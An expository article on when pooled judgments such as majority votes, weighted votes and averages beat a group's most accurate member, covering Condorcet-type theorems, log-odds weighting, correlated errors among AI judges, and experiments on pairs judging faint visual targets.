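# When pooled groups beat their most accurate member

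## What it means for a group to beat its best member

When several people judge the same thing separately, combining their judgments usually gives a more accurate answer than a typical member would. Psychologists call this the wisdom of the crowd. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the idea to Aristotle's *Politics* and credits one of the first measurements to Francis Galton, who reported in 1907 that the median of about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox was within 1% of the true figure.

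Some of those 800 people probably came even closer. With a single ox, that could easily be luck, so a fair test needs many cases. The best member of a group is the rater with the highest accuracy over a whole set of cases, and beating that person is much harder for a group than beating a typical member.

### Three raters and ten X-rays

Suppose three radiologists, Ana, Ben and Cara, each look at the same ten X-rays and say, without conferring, whether they see a fracture. Ana gets nine right, and Ben and Cara get six each, so the average score is seven. For each X-ray, their clinic adopts the answer that at least two of them gave. How many does the clinic get right?

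The three scores are not enough to work that out. It also matters which X-rays each of them misread. Here are three ways the errors could fall, with everybody's score the same throughout:

| How the errors fall | Ana misreads | Ben misreads | Cara misreads | Majority misreads | Majority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Cara share two errors | 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4 | 8 |
| Nobody shares an error | 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | none | 10 |
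| Ben and Cara share all four errors | 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 |

In the top row, the majority vote scores eight, which beats the average radiologist's seven but not Ana's score. The vote is perfect, and beats Ana too, if Ben and Cara share no mistakes, but it falls below the average radiologist if they make exactly the same ones.

Ana gets nine X-rays right on her own. On X-ray 10, the other two outvote her when she is wrong, which gains one case. On X-rays 3 and 4, in the top row, they outvote her when she is right, which loses two, so the group gets eight right. Outvoting the best member helps only when she is wrong, so the more accurate she is, the less the group can gain from it. Ana makes only one error, so her colleagues can add at most one case to her score, but they can take away as many as four.

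*Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, considers three equally accurate classifiers, which are programs that sort objects into categories. Each is right on six objects out of ten. Their errors can fall in 28 different ways, and the majority vote gets between four and nine objects right. It beats the individual score in 12 of the 28 arrangements, equals it in 11 and falls short in 5. These counts are not odds, since nobody knows which arrangements are likely in practice. Equal accuracy is therefore not enough to guarantee that the group wins, nor is it necessary, as the middle row above shows.

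### Better than whom?

A claim that a group did "better than individuals" can refer to any of three comparisons.

The easiest standard for a group to meet is beating its average member. Research on teams calls this "weak synergy". *Collective intelligence in teams*, a review of that research, contrasts it with "strong synergy", where the team does better than its best-performing individual. Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014), in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, use the same two standards for groups that decide by discussion.

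Strong synergy usually means that the group beats whichever member turns out to have scored highest on the cases. This standard is slightly too hard, because the top scorer has usually had some luck. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. Over ten cases, the highest of their three scores will average about 8.2, though each rater's expected score is only 7. The distortion shrinks as the number of cases grows, but in a small study it can make a useful group look like a failure.

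The clinic has to choose without hindsight, so its practical alternative to a vote is to follow the radiologist it would pick from past records or reputation, and it may pick wrongly. In the top row of the table, the vote scores eight, following Ana scores nine, and following either of the others scores six. Picking one radiologist is therefore the better policy only if the clinic has more than a two-in-three chance of picking Ana.

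Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, turned this third comparison into a general definition for numerical estimates, with error measured as the squared distance from the truth. A crowd is wise if a weighted average of its members' estimates has an expected error no larger than that of one member drawn at random. The draw can give every member the same chance, which compares the crowd with its average member, or it can favour members with good records, which compares the crowd with a sensible but fallible pick.

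They conclude that using a weighted average is almost always better than selecting the single best member, unless one can identify that member with certainty. This result concerns averages of numbers, where one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and the weights can differ between members. A yes/no vote in which everyone counts the same has neither advantage, so the result does not really conflict with findings that favor following Ana over such a vote.

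### Why beating the average says little about beating the best

The group's lead over its best member equals its lead over the average member minus the best member's lead over the average. In the top row of the table, the vote is one case ahead of the average and Ana is two ahead, so the vote is one case behind her. A study that reports only how far its groups beat the average omits the best member's lead, which depends on how much the members differ in accuracy. If they are all equally accurate, that lead is zero, and beating the average is the same as beating the best.

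Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues (2018), in *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, used readings that 13 chiropractors and radiologists had made of 300 X-rays of the lower spine. They randomly drew 250 groups each of three, five, seven and nine raters, and had each group vote on every image. They measured accuracy with Youden's index, which is the share of abnormal images classified correctly plus the share of normal images classified correctly, minus one. Every group scored higher than its average member.

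They then compared the majority with the most accurate rater in every possible trio. They identified that rater using 70% of the images and ran the comparison on the other 30%, which made the test fair because the rater was chosen beforehand. The majority tended to win when the three raters had similar accuracy and to lose when their accuracy differed widely. A hospital could not have learned this from the earlier comparison, in which the majority always beat the average member.

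Large crowds of amateurs show a milder form of the same gap. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* ranked the crowd's answer among individual answers and found that it averaged about the 65th percentile on single questions. The crowd stayed consistent while even the best individuals sometimes did badly on a question, so over whole topics it rose to about the 85th percentile, with roughly 15 people in every 100 still ahead of it.

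### Pooling, discussion and advice

A pooling rule turns several judgments of one case into a single answer. The clinic's rule was majority vote. Averaging is the usual rule for numbers, and another common rule takes the answer of whoever is most confident. A rule can also leave people out. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, passes on the advice to average only the top judges when past performance can be used to rank them.

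Equal weighting means counting every rater's judgment the same, regardless of accuracy. The clinic used it, which is why Ben and Cara could overrule Ana. A rule that gave Ana enough extra weight would reproduce her answers and score nine in every row, matching the best member but giving up the perfect ten in the middle row. The result depends on the rule, so when a report says a group lost to its best member, it is worth asking which rule produced the group's answer.

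Error correlation is the degree to which two raters are wrong on the same cases. The table runs from Ben and Cara sharing no errors to sharing all of them, and that change alone lowers the vote's score from ten to six. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of how well humans and AI models detect synthetic legal evidence, measured something very close to this across 999 images. For each pair of raters, it computed the correlation between being right on an image, where 1 would mean that both were right and wrong on exactly the same images. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of AI models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between the humans and any single model. All else equal, a human is therefore more likely than another model to be right where a given model fails.

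The trios of spine readers were simulated groups, which researchers assemble afterwards from judgments people made alone. This takes little effort and lets researchers try many group sizes and rules on the same readings. The drawback, which Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge, is that the same few raters appear in many groups, so 250 simulated groups are much weaker evidence than 250 separate ones would be.

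Results about simulated groups don't automatically apply to committees, or vice versa, because people in a discussion can explain what they saw, convey how sure they are and change their minds. They can also defer to a senior colleague or stop trying. How much the talking itself contributes is debatable. The Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* points out that in a task where pairs looked for a faint visual target, taking the more confident person's answer gives the same benefit as the pair's joint decision, without any conversation.

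With advice, one person sees someone else's answer and then decides alone, free to copy or ignore it. The final accuracy therefore depends on how well that person can tell good advice from bad, which a pooling rule never requires of anyone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for people working with AI in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They use "hybridization" for combining human and AI ratings made separately, and "rater assistance" for giving the human an AI helper.

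### The similar-competence condition

The central finding is that a pooled group beats its best member only when the members' accuracies are close, and that otherwise it is better to follow the best member. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) found this in perception, in pairs of people who discussed faint images. In 2016 researchers found it again in breast and skin cancer diagnosis, using simulated groups that had no discussion, as the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes.

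This pattern is found in data, but it isn't mathematically necessary. In the middle row of the table, Ana is far better than her colleagues, yet the vote still beats her. That was possible because no two radiologists failed on the same X-ray. Real raters usually share some errors, partly because a blurred or unusual image is hard for everybody.

The condition matters for AI because developers use ratings both to check their models and to train them, and the available raters differ widely in accuracy. They include people hired online, specialists, and AI judges, which are AI models that rate the outputs of AI models. When Jain and colleagues had people and an AI rater check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences, individual people were right 75.1% of the time on average, a majority vote of people 80.6%, and the AI rater 87.7%. The vote beat the average person but fell seven points short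 of the best rater available. Pooling may also add little when accuracies are closer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of three people with AI models on safety-related tasks. The committees scored 62.5% and one of the models 65.3%, and the methods tried for choosing between the two answers were, on average, little better than the more accurate source alone. It may also be unclear which source is more accurate. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), human reviewers and an AI judge assessed the same kind of business conversations, and which did better depended on which quality of the conversation they were rating and changed over time.

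## What the mathematics of voting and averaging predicts

Whether the clinic's vote beat Ana depended on which X-rays each radiologist misread, which nobody knows in advance. Probability models instead assign each rater a fixed probability p of being right on any case. The best member is the rater with the highest p, and is known beforehand. Most of the results below also assume that raters err independently, meaning that one rater's mistake on a case doesn't change the chance of another's. Under these assumptions, each pooling rule has an exact boundary between the groups that beat their best member and the groups that don't.

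### From two voters to three

Suppose two people answer a yes/no question and a coin decides whenever they disagree. The pair is right if both members are right, wrong if both are wrong, and right half the time if they split. Its accuracy is therefore the mean of the two accuracies, (p₁ + p₂)/2. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan derive the same formula in *Are Two Better than One?*. A 0.9 rater and a 0.7 rater together score 0.8. The pair can never beat its better member, and it equals that member only if the two are equally accurate. This holds whether or not their errors are independent. To do better, the pair needs a better way than a coin to settle disagreements, such as using each member's confidence, as in the experiments on pairs judging faint images.

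With a third voter there are no ties. Outvoting the best member can gain or lose a case, as it did with Ana. If p₁ is the best member's accuracy, the chance of a gain is (1 − p₁)p₂p₃ and the chance of a loss is p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). The majority comes out ahead if the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to

p₂/(1 − p₂) × p₃/(1 − p₃) > p₁/(1 − p₁).

A rater's odds of being right are p/(1 − p), so a 0.9 rater has odds of 9. The majority beats the best member exactly when the product of the other two raters' odds exceeds the best member's odds. Two equally accurate partners of a 0.9 rater would each need odds above 3, or accuracy above 0.75. Ben and Cara, at 0.6, have odds of 1.5 each, and the product is 2.25, which is less than 9. If the three radiologists erred independently, their majority would be right 79.2% of the time, close to the eight out of ten in the top row of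 the earlier table.

| Best member's accuracy | Two equal partners must each exceed | Largest tolerable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

How close the partners must be to the best member depends on how accurate that member is. Partners who trail by ten points can improve on a rater with 0.8 accuracy, but not on one with 0.99 accuracy. Equally accurate partners never help if they trail by more than about 15 points. Partners can also differ in accuracy. For example, adding a 0.85 rater and a 0.62 rater is just enough to improve on a 0.9 rater.

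A modest change in one voter's accuracy can determine whether a group beats its best member. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) consider three independent voters with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The best policy is to let the 0.70 voter decide alone, since a majority vote would be right only 67.3% of the time. If the weakest voter improves from 0.55 to 0.65, majority voting becomes the best rule, with an accuracy of 71.9%.

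Similar accuracies do not in themselves make a vote more accurate. Three raters who are each right with probability 0.7 reach 78.4% by majority, while a group of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 has the same average accuracy and reaches 79.2%. In *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, Feld and Grofman (1984) prove that if nobody is worse than chance, spreading the accuracies out around the same average never lowers the majority's accuracy. The uneven group loses to its best member only because that member's accuracy is 0.9 instead of 0.7, while the majority's accuracy is barely higher.

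### Larger groups

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the founding result in 1785. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) lists its assumptions: voters are independent and equally accurate, decide by simple majority, and choose between two options that are equally likely to be correct. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty if each voter is right more than half the time, and falls towards zero if each is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 80% of the time, thirteen voters are enough for the majority to be right more than 99% of the time.

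Weaker voters need a larger group to reach the same accuracy. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 82.6% of the time with 21 voters, 89.8% with 39, and 90.3% with 41. It therefore takes about 40 of these voters, judging independently, to beat one who is right 90% of the time. In this theory, small groups need members of similar accuracy to beat their best member, but enough independent voters can make up for almost any gap.

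Large groups don't need equal accuracies either. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) shows that the majority still approaches certainty as the group grows, as long as the average accuracy stays above one half. This result doesn't extend to small groups when some members are worse than chance. In one of the paper's examples, an infallible person joins two partners who are each right 28% of the time. The average accuracy is 52%, but the majority is right 48% of the time.

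Committees usually grow by one or two people at a time, and the effect of such small additions is harder to predict. Feld and Grofman's results here assume that nobody is worse than chance and that a coin toss settles ties. Someone who joins a group with a higher average accuracy than their own always does better than they would alone, but the group may do worse. For example, a group of two infallible members and one who guesses always has a correct majority. Suppose a rater with an accuracy of 0.9 joins, which is above the group's average of 0.83. In 5% of cases the newcomer and the guesser are both wrong, the vote is tied at two each, and the coin toss gives the wrong answer half the time. The group's accuracy therefore drops to 97.5%. Feld and Grofman show that a newcomer is certain to help only if they are more accurate than the group's existing majority vote, which is a much higher bar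 than being better than the average member.

Adding people in pairs keeps the number of voters odd and avoids ties. Two newcomers can change a result only when the existing vote was decided by a single vote and they both side with the minority. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan prove that the pair makes the majority more accurate whenever the product of their odds of being right exceeds the odds of the best existing member, the same condition as in the three-voter case. Weaker people can therefore improve a vote, although a stronger person can make it worse. In their example, adding two raters who are right 60% and 65% of the time to a group of raters who are each right 70% of the time helps whatever the group's size. With three original members, the majority's accuracy rises from 78.4% to 79.6%.

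### Averages of numbers

Averaging has a different boundary, because two numbers can err in opposite directions. Suppose two people estimate a quantity and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of their errors, which measure the typical size of a miss, with σ₁ the smaller. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors. The expected squared error of the plain average is

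(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4,

and the better estimator's is σ₁². The average is therefore more accurate when

σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂ < 3σ₁².

When two estimators' errors are uncorrelated, their average beats the better one as long as the weaker one's typical error is less than √3, or about 1.73, times as large. This limit falls as the errors become correlated, to 1.46 times at a correlation of 0.3, 1.30 at 0.5 and 1.11 at 0.8. At a correlation of 1, averaging cannot help. Pooling two yes/no votes and breaking ties with a coin flip, by contrast, can never beat the more accurate voter.

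Unequal weights allow an average to beat its better member in more cases. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) gives the condition under which some weighted average of two estimators, with both weights positive, beats them both. The condition amounts to requiring that ρ, the correlation between their errors, be smaller than σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the better estimator's typical error to the weaker one's. If the weaker estimator's typical error is twice as large and the errors are uncorrelated, the plain average has a squared error 25% higher than the better estimator's. Giving the better estimator four fifths of the weight makes the squared error 20% lower instead. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the weaker estimator would be zero.

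The assumption that neither person tends to estimate too high or too low matters a lot. If both overestimate by ten, any weighted average of their estimates is also ten too high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* notes that the average of very many independent estimates converges on the truth only if the estimates are correct in expectation, and it regards that as the suspicious premise.

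### Votes that count differently

Weighting votes can also make a group more accurate than its best member. Shapley and Grofman consider five independent voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong voter alone. If each strong voter's vote counts three times as much as a weak voter's, the group is right 92.7% of the time. The two strong voters then decide whenever they agree. When they disagree, the three weak voters break the tie, and their majority is right 64.8% of the time, which is better than chance.

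The best weights can be derived by assuming that the two answers are equally common and that each rater is equally likely to err whichever one is true. A "yes" from a rater who is right 90% of the time then multiplies the odds that the true answer is yes by 9, and a "no" divides them by 9. If the raters err independently, their factors multiply, and the most accurate policy is to choose the answer with odds above 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each rater casts a vote with weight log(p/(1 − p)), called the log-odds weight, where p is the probability that the rater is right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush in 1982, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) applies it to groups of AI language models.

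Under log-odds weighting, a rater with 0.9 accuracy counts as much as about 5.4 raters with 0.6 accuracy. Four 0.6 raters therefore cannot outweigh one 0.9 rater even when they all agree, so the optimal rule for these five is always to follow the best member. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) states the general result that the optimally weighted vote is strictly more accurate than every individual unless one member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined.

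Here is what happens when a 0.9 rater is joined by different numbers of independent 0.6 raters:

| Number of 0.6 raters added | Accuracy with equal weights | Accuracy with log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 78.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| 20 | 86.1% | 92.3% |
| 32 | 90.1% | 94.2% |
| 40 | 92.0% | 95.2% |

With equal weights, the first few weak raters lower the group's accuracy by more than ten points, and it takes 32 of them to regain the accuracy of the 0.9 rater alone. With log-odds weights, adding raters never lowers accuracy. This holds for any correctly weighted rule, because the best way to use a newcomer's answers can't be worse than ignoring them. Someone who guesses gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their answers count as evidence for the opposite.

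The similar-competence condition therefore applies only when votes are weighted equally or badly. Even with perfect weights, though, a few weak raters add very little. At least six 0.6 raters are needed to overrule the 0.9 rater, and adding six raises the accuracy from 90.0% to about 90.1%, which may not justify paying them.

The weights needn't be exact, because they affect decisions only by determining which combinations of voters win. In Shapley and Grofman's group of five, a weak voter can have any weight above zero and below two thirds of a strong voter's without changing any decision. Equal weighting fails in this group because it lets three weak voters overrule two strong ones.

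### When raters share their errors

The mathematical predictions depend mostly on the assumption that raters are independent, which is rarely true. Raters can answer in secret and still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to common causes, such as misleading evidence that everyone sees or a shared method.

Cases that mislead most people can undo the advantage of a larger group. Suppose the 0.6 raters are each right 70% of the time on three quarters of the cases and 30% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Their average accuracy is still 0.6, and the correlation between any two raters' errors is only 0.125, but the majority of 41 is now right about 75% of the time, down from 90%. Adding raters won't help, because a large crowd gets nearly all the ordinary cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. The earlier result that forty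 weak raters could outvote a 0.9 rater assumed there were no such cases.

Shared errors also make log-odds weights wrong. Suppose a group has one rater who is right 90% of the time and three who are right 70% of the time and always give identical answers. The formula treats those three as independent, so their combined weight is larger than the 90% rater's. The group then follows them every time, and its accuracy falls to 70%. The correct weights would treat the three as one rater. An added rater is therefore harmless only if the weights account for overlapping errors as well as accuracy.

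Negatively correlated errors have the opposite effect. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three voters is certain to be wrong on each case, though nobody knows which, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. Each voter is right 60% of the time overall, but their majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 64.8% for three independent voters with the same accuracy. Because a unanimous vote is always wrong here, reversing unanimous votes raises the accuracy to 82%, although no set of weights can reproduce that rule.

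AI judges' errors have a large positive correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from seven developers to judge a thousand pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so the panel met the similar-competence condition. A majority vote of independent voters with the same error patterns would have been about 94% accurate. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0%, and its best member, identified afterwards on the same items, scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member.

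Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, with the correct answers available, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, because reweighting can't supply information that the judges collectively lack.

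Other groups of AI models show much the same thing. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that majority voting beat the best member in about 10% of three-model groups when the best member was identified afterwards on the same questions. In a fairer test, which chose the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the share rose to only about 19%. Part of the best member's usual lead therefore comes from choosing it in hindsight.

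### When nobody knows the accuracies

Log-odds weights require an estimate of each rater's accuracy. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), errors in these estimates are one reason simple averages of forecasts have so often beaten more sophisticated weights.

Katsikopoulos and King (2010), in *Swarm Intelligence in Animal Groups*, ask how much depends on whether a group decides once or many times. They simulated groups of 3 to 15 animals choosing between two options, and compared a majority vote with following the most accurate member. For one-off decisions, they assumed that the group could recognise this expert. Following the expert did about as well as the vote when members were right 90% of the time on average. It did better when the average was 50% or 10%, as would be expected, since many members of those groups were worse than chance and the vote counted their choices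 as cast. When they made the expert harder to identify, by letting members sometimes copy a less accurate leader, following the true expert still did better than the vote, by 83% to 75%.

One analysis of repeated decisions concludes that majority voting is almost always superior to following the expert. Groups started with one of these two rules at random and updated their estimates of each member's accuracy after every decision. Within about 20 decisions, they had mostly settled on voting, except that groups whose first decision had a 90% chance of being right slightly favoured the expert.

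This part of the model tracks which rule the groups use, not how accurate they are under each rule, so it doesn't show that experience favours voting in general. More importantly, in the model every member gets equal credit or blame after a majority decision, including those who voted the other way. A group that learns like this can never find out who its best member is. By contrast, when a hospital checks each radiologist's own readings against confirmed diagnoses, every additional case makes it easier to identify the best member and estimate the right weights.

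## Experiments with pairs judging faint images

A pair that settles its disagreements by tossing a coin cannot be more accurate than its better member, but telling each other how sure they are can help. In 2010, Bahrami and colleagues measured how much it helps pairs of people looking for a faint visual target. Their model also predicts how much two people can differ in accuracy before working together makes them less accurate than the better one alone.

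### The contrast task

On each trial, both members of a pair watched two displays, one after the other. Each display showed six small striped patches in a circle for 85 milliseconds. One of the twelve patches had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately judged whether it had appeared in the first display or the second. They then saw each other's answers and, if these differed, talked until they settled on one. In most of the experiments, they then learned which answer was correct.

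The odd patch stood out more on some trials than on others, so Bahrami and colleagues could plot how often a person answered "second display" against the difference in contrast. The plot for someone with sharp vision climbs steeply, because a small difference is enough to change the answer. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each plot and took its slope, s, as the person's perceptual sensitivity. The slope is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the person's impression of the contrast, so more noise makes the curve shallower. The pair's joint answers produce a curve too, and the pair beats its better member when its curve is steeper than both individual curves.

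The researchers identified the better member afterwards, from the same trials, so the comparison slightly understates any gain the pair makes.

### Four ways to settle a disagreement

Bahrami and colleagues compared four models of what partners might tell each other. In the first, they exchange only their answers and toss a coin when these differ. In the second, they again exchange only answers, but they learn from feedback who is right more often and end up always following that person. In the third, they tell each other how confident they are on each trial and go with the more confident one. In the fourth, each separately conveys the contrast they perceived and how reliable their perception is, and the pair combines these in the best possible way. This model comes from research on how a single brain combines sight and touch.

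Each model gives an upper limit on the pair's sensitivity. The last three columns of this table show that limit as a multiple of the better member's sensitivity:

| Model | Pair's sensitivity | Equal partners | Weaker partner 60% as sensitive | Weaker partner 20% as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Follow the better member | the larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
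| Share confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Share the signal | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.17 | 1.02 |

The last two models both predict a gain of 41% when partners are equally accurate, so only pairs with very unequal partners can distinguish them. For those pairs, the model in which partners share confidence predicts that they do worse together than the better partner would alone, while the model in which they share the signal still predicts a very slight gain.

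### Where the 41% threshold comes from

Let d be the true difference in contrast, positive if the odd patch was in the second display. The first person's impression, x₁, equals d on average but has noise with standard deviation σ₁. In the model, that person's confidence depends on x₁/σ₁, the number of standard deviations between the impression and "no difference". When two people disagree, their impressions have opposite signs, and going with the more confident one is the same as taking the sign of

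x₁/σ₁ + x₂/σ₂.

Each term has a standard deviation of 1, so if the two people's noise is independent, the sum has a standard deviation of √2. Its average is d(1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂). Dividing the average by the standard deviation shows how reliably the sum points the right way, and since sensitivity is proportional to 1/σ, the pair's sensitivity is (s₁ + s₂)/√2. If s₁ is the larger, the pair beats its better member only when s₁ + s₂ is greater than √2 × s₁, or

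s₂/s₁ > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

The weaker partner therefore needs more than about 41% of the stronger partner's sensitivity.

Honest confidence can do harm when a weak observer takes a strong impression at face value. Someone who sees almost nothing but noise still gets an impression two standard deviations strong on about one trial in twenty, and on those trials can overrule a partner who saw the target. This can happen because confidence in this model is not the same as the true chance of being right. If two people reported their true chances and erred independently, going with the more confident one could never make them less accurate than the better member, because it would be equivalent to weighting each answer by its log-odds of being right on that trial.

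Sharing the signal corrects for this. The best combination of the two impressions is x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂², which is the earlier sum with each person's confidence multiplied by that person's sensitivity. The same division then gives the pair a sensitivity of √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never smaller than s₁. The third model weights both people's confidence equally, and the fourth differs only in giving less weight to the less sensitive person's confidence.

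The threshold looks more generous when stated in terms of accuracy. At a contrast where the stronger observer is right 90% of the time, a partner at the threshold is right only 70% of the time. At a fainter contrast, where the stronger observer is right 70% of the time, the same partner is right about 59% of the time. If two observers are right 90% and 60% of the time, as Ana and Ben were, their sensitivities differ fivefold. Such a pair would be right 75% of the time if they settled disagreements by coin flip, and 86% of the time if they went with whoever was more confident. If they could share the signal itself, they would be right 90.4% of the time, barely more often than the stronger observer alone.

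### What the four experiments found

The first experiment used 15 pairs who saw identical images. In every pair, the weaker member had more than half the stronger member's sensitivity, so both sharing models predicted a gain. The pairs beat their better members, with t(14) = 5.24 and p < 0.001. (A t value is the average difference divided by its uncertainty, and the number in brackets is one less than the number of comparisons. Differences with t values above about 2 or below about −2 usually count as reliable.) This result rules out the coin flip and the policy of following the better member, since neither can produce a gain.

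Bahrami and colleagues needed unequal partners to tell the remaining two models apart, so in the second experiment, with 11 pairs, they added visual noise to one person's images, to both or to neither. They changed the arrangement at random from trial to trial without telling the participants. Pairs beat their better member when both people had noise (t(10) = 2.50, p = 0.03) and when neither did (t(10) = 3.38, p = 0.007), but not when only one did.

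Across the 22 unequal cases, two from each pair, the joint answers were about as good as the better member's (t(21) = 0.68, p = 0.54). According to the paper's abstract, two heads were worse than the better one when observers had very different sensitivities, but the support for this is narrower than that wording suggests. Most pairs did worse than their better member in the cases below about 40%, but some of the 22 cases lay above the 41% threshold, where the model predicts a gain. The average for unequal pairs is strong evidence against the signal-sharing model, which predicted clearly better performance than these pairs achieved (t(21) = 4.52, p < 0.001).

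The researchers also fitted a straight line through all 44 results, relating the pair's advantage to how similar its members were. Its intercept was 0.74 and its slope 0.60; the confidence model predicts 0.71 for both. The line crosses the break-even point at a similarity ratio of 0.43, close to the predicted 0.41. This match calls for some caution because the 44 results come from only 11 pairs. Both quantities also have the better member's sensitivity as their denominator, so errors in measuring it push both the same way and make them look more closely related than they are.

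The last two experiments showed that pairs needed to communicate to beat their better member, but did not need feedback. In the third, 14 pairs could share only their answers, and when they disagreed the computer picked one of them to decide. They received feedback after every trial, so they could have learned whom to trust, but they did no better than their better member (t(13) = 0.18, p = 0.85) and much worse than the confidence model predicted (t(13) = 5.91, p < 0.0001). In the fourth, 11 pairs talked freely and beat their better member even though they never learned the correct answers (t(10) = 2.68, p = 0.022).

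Adolescents show the same gain. In *Group decision-making is optimal in adolescence*, 18 younger pairs had on average 1.13 times the sensitivity of their better member, and 16 older pairs had 1.25 times. The weaker partners averaged 70% of the stronger partners' sensitivity in the younger group and 76% in the older group. At those ratios, the confidence formula gives limits of about 1.20 and 1.24. These results do not test the threshold, because both average ratios are well above it.

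### When the weaker partner is always the same person

In the second experiment, the noise moved between partners from trial to trial, so nobody could work out whom to trust. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) removed this obstacle in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*. They first tested everyone alone, then gave the noisy images to the less sensitive member of each pair on every trial. After each trial, both partners saw who had been right.

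Fifteen pairs who talked did reliably worse than their better member (t(14) = −2.34, p = 0.03), even though the weaker partner's failures were easy to see. This is clearer evidence of a loss than anything in the 2010 experiments.

Another 15 pairs faced the same handicap but could not talk. They wore earphones, sat with a screen between them, and showed their confidence by moving a marker up to five steps along a line. These pairs did about as well as their better member (t(14) = 1.42, p = 0.17) and better than the pairs who talked (t(28) = 2.61, p = 0.014). Since ability was unequal in both groups, it cannot be the whole cause of the talking pairs' loss, and something about their conversations made the loss worse.

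When partners saw equally clear images, however, conversation worked better than markers. Pairs who talked made a large gain over their better member (t(14) = 5.38), while pairs who used only the markers made a smaller, statistically uncertain gain (t(14) = 2.00, p = 0.064). Combining markers with conversation worked less well than conversation alone. The researchers suggest that rating one's own confidence takes attention away from the discussion. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, a review of this work, recommends free discussion only for partners of similar competence.

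### The same gain without a conversation

If pairs gain by following the more confident member, they may not need to meet. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) had 38 students do the contrast task individually and rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Koriat then sorted them into 19 simulated pairs and used the more confident member's answer on each trial.

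Taking the more confident answer in each pair was right 69.88% of the time, compared with 67.82% for the better members and 66.98% for the weaker ones. The gain over the better members was only about two percentage points, but it appeared in 18 of the 19 pairs. Taking the most confident answer of three people raised accuracy to 71.88%. The more confident answer also beat the better member on general knowledge, when 60 students judged which of two European countries was larger or had more people. On area, the more confident answer was right 81.4% of the time and the better member 78.4%. On population, the figures were 82.0% and 79.7%.

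Koriat had matched the partners for accuracy, and in the contrast task they ended up less than one percentage point apart. The result therefore shows that a confidence rule can reproduce the gain when partners are about equally accurate, but not what the rule does when their accuracy differs. Koriat also rescaled the ratings to give everyone the same average confidence and spread, which stops a habitually confident person from deciding all of the pair's answers. For these matched pairs, the raw ratings produced the same pattern.

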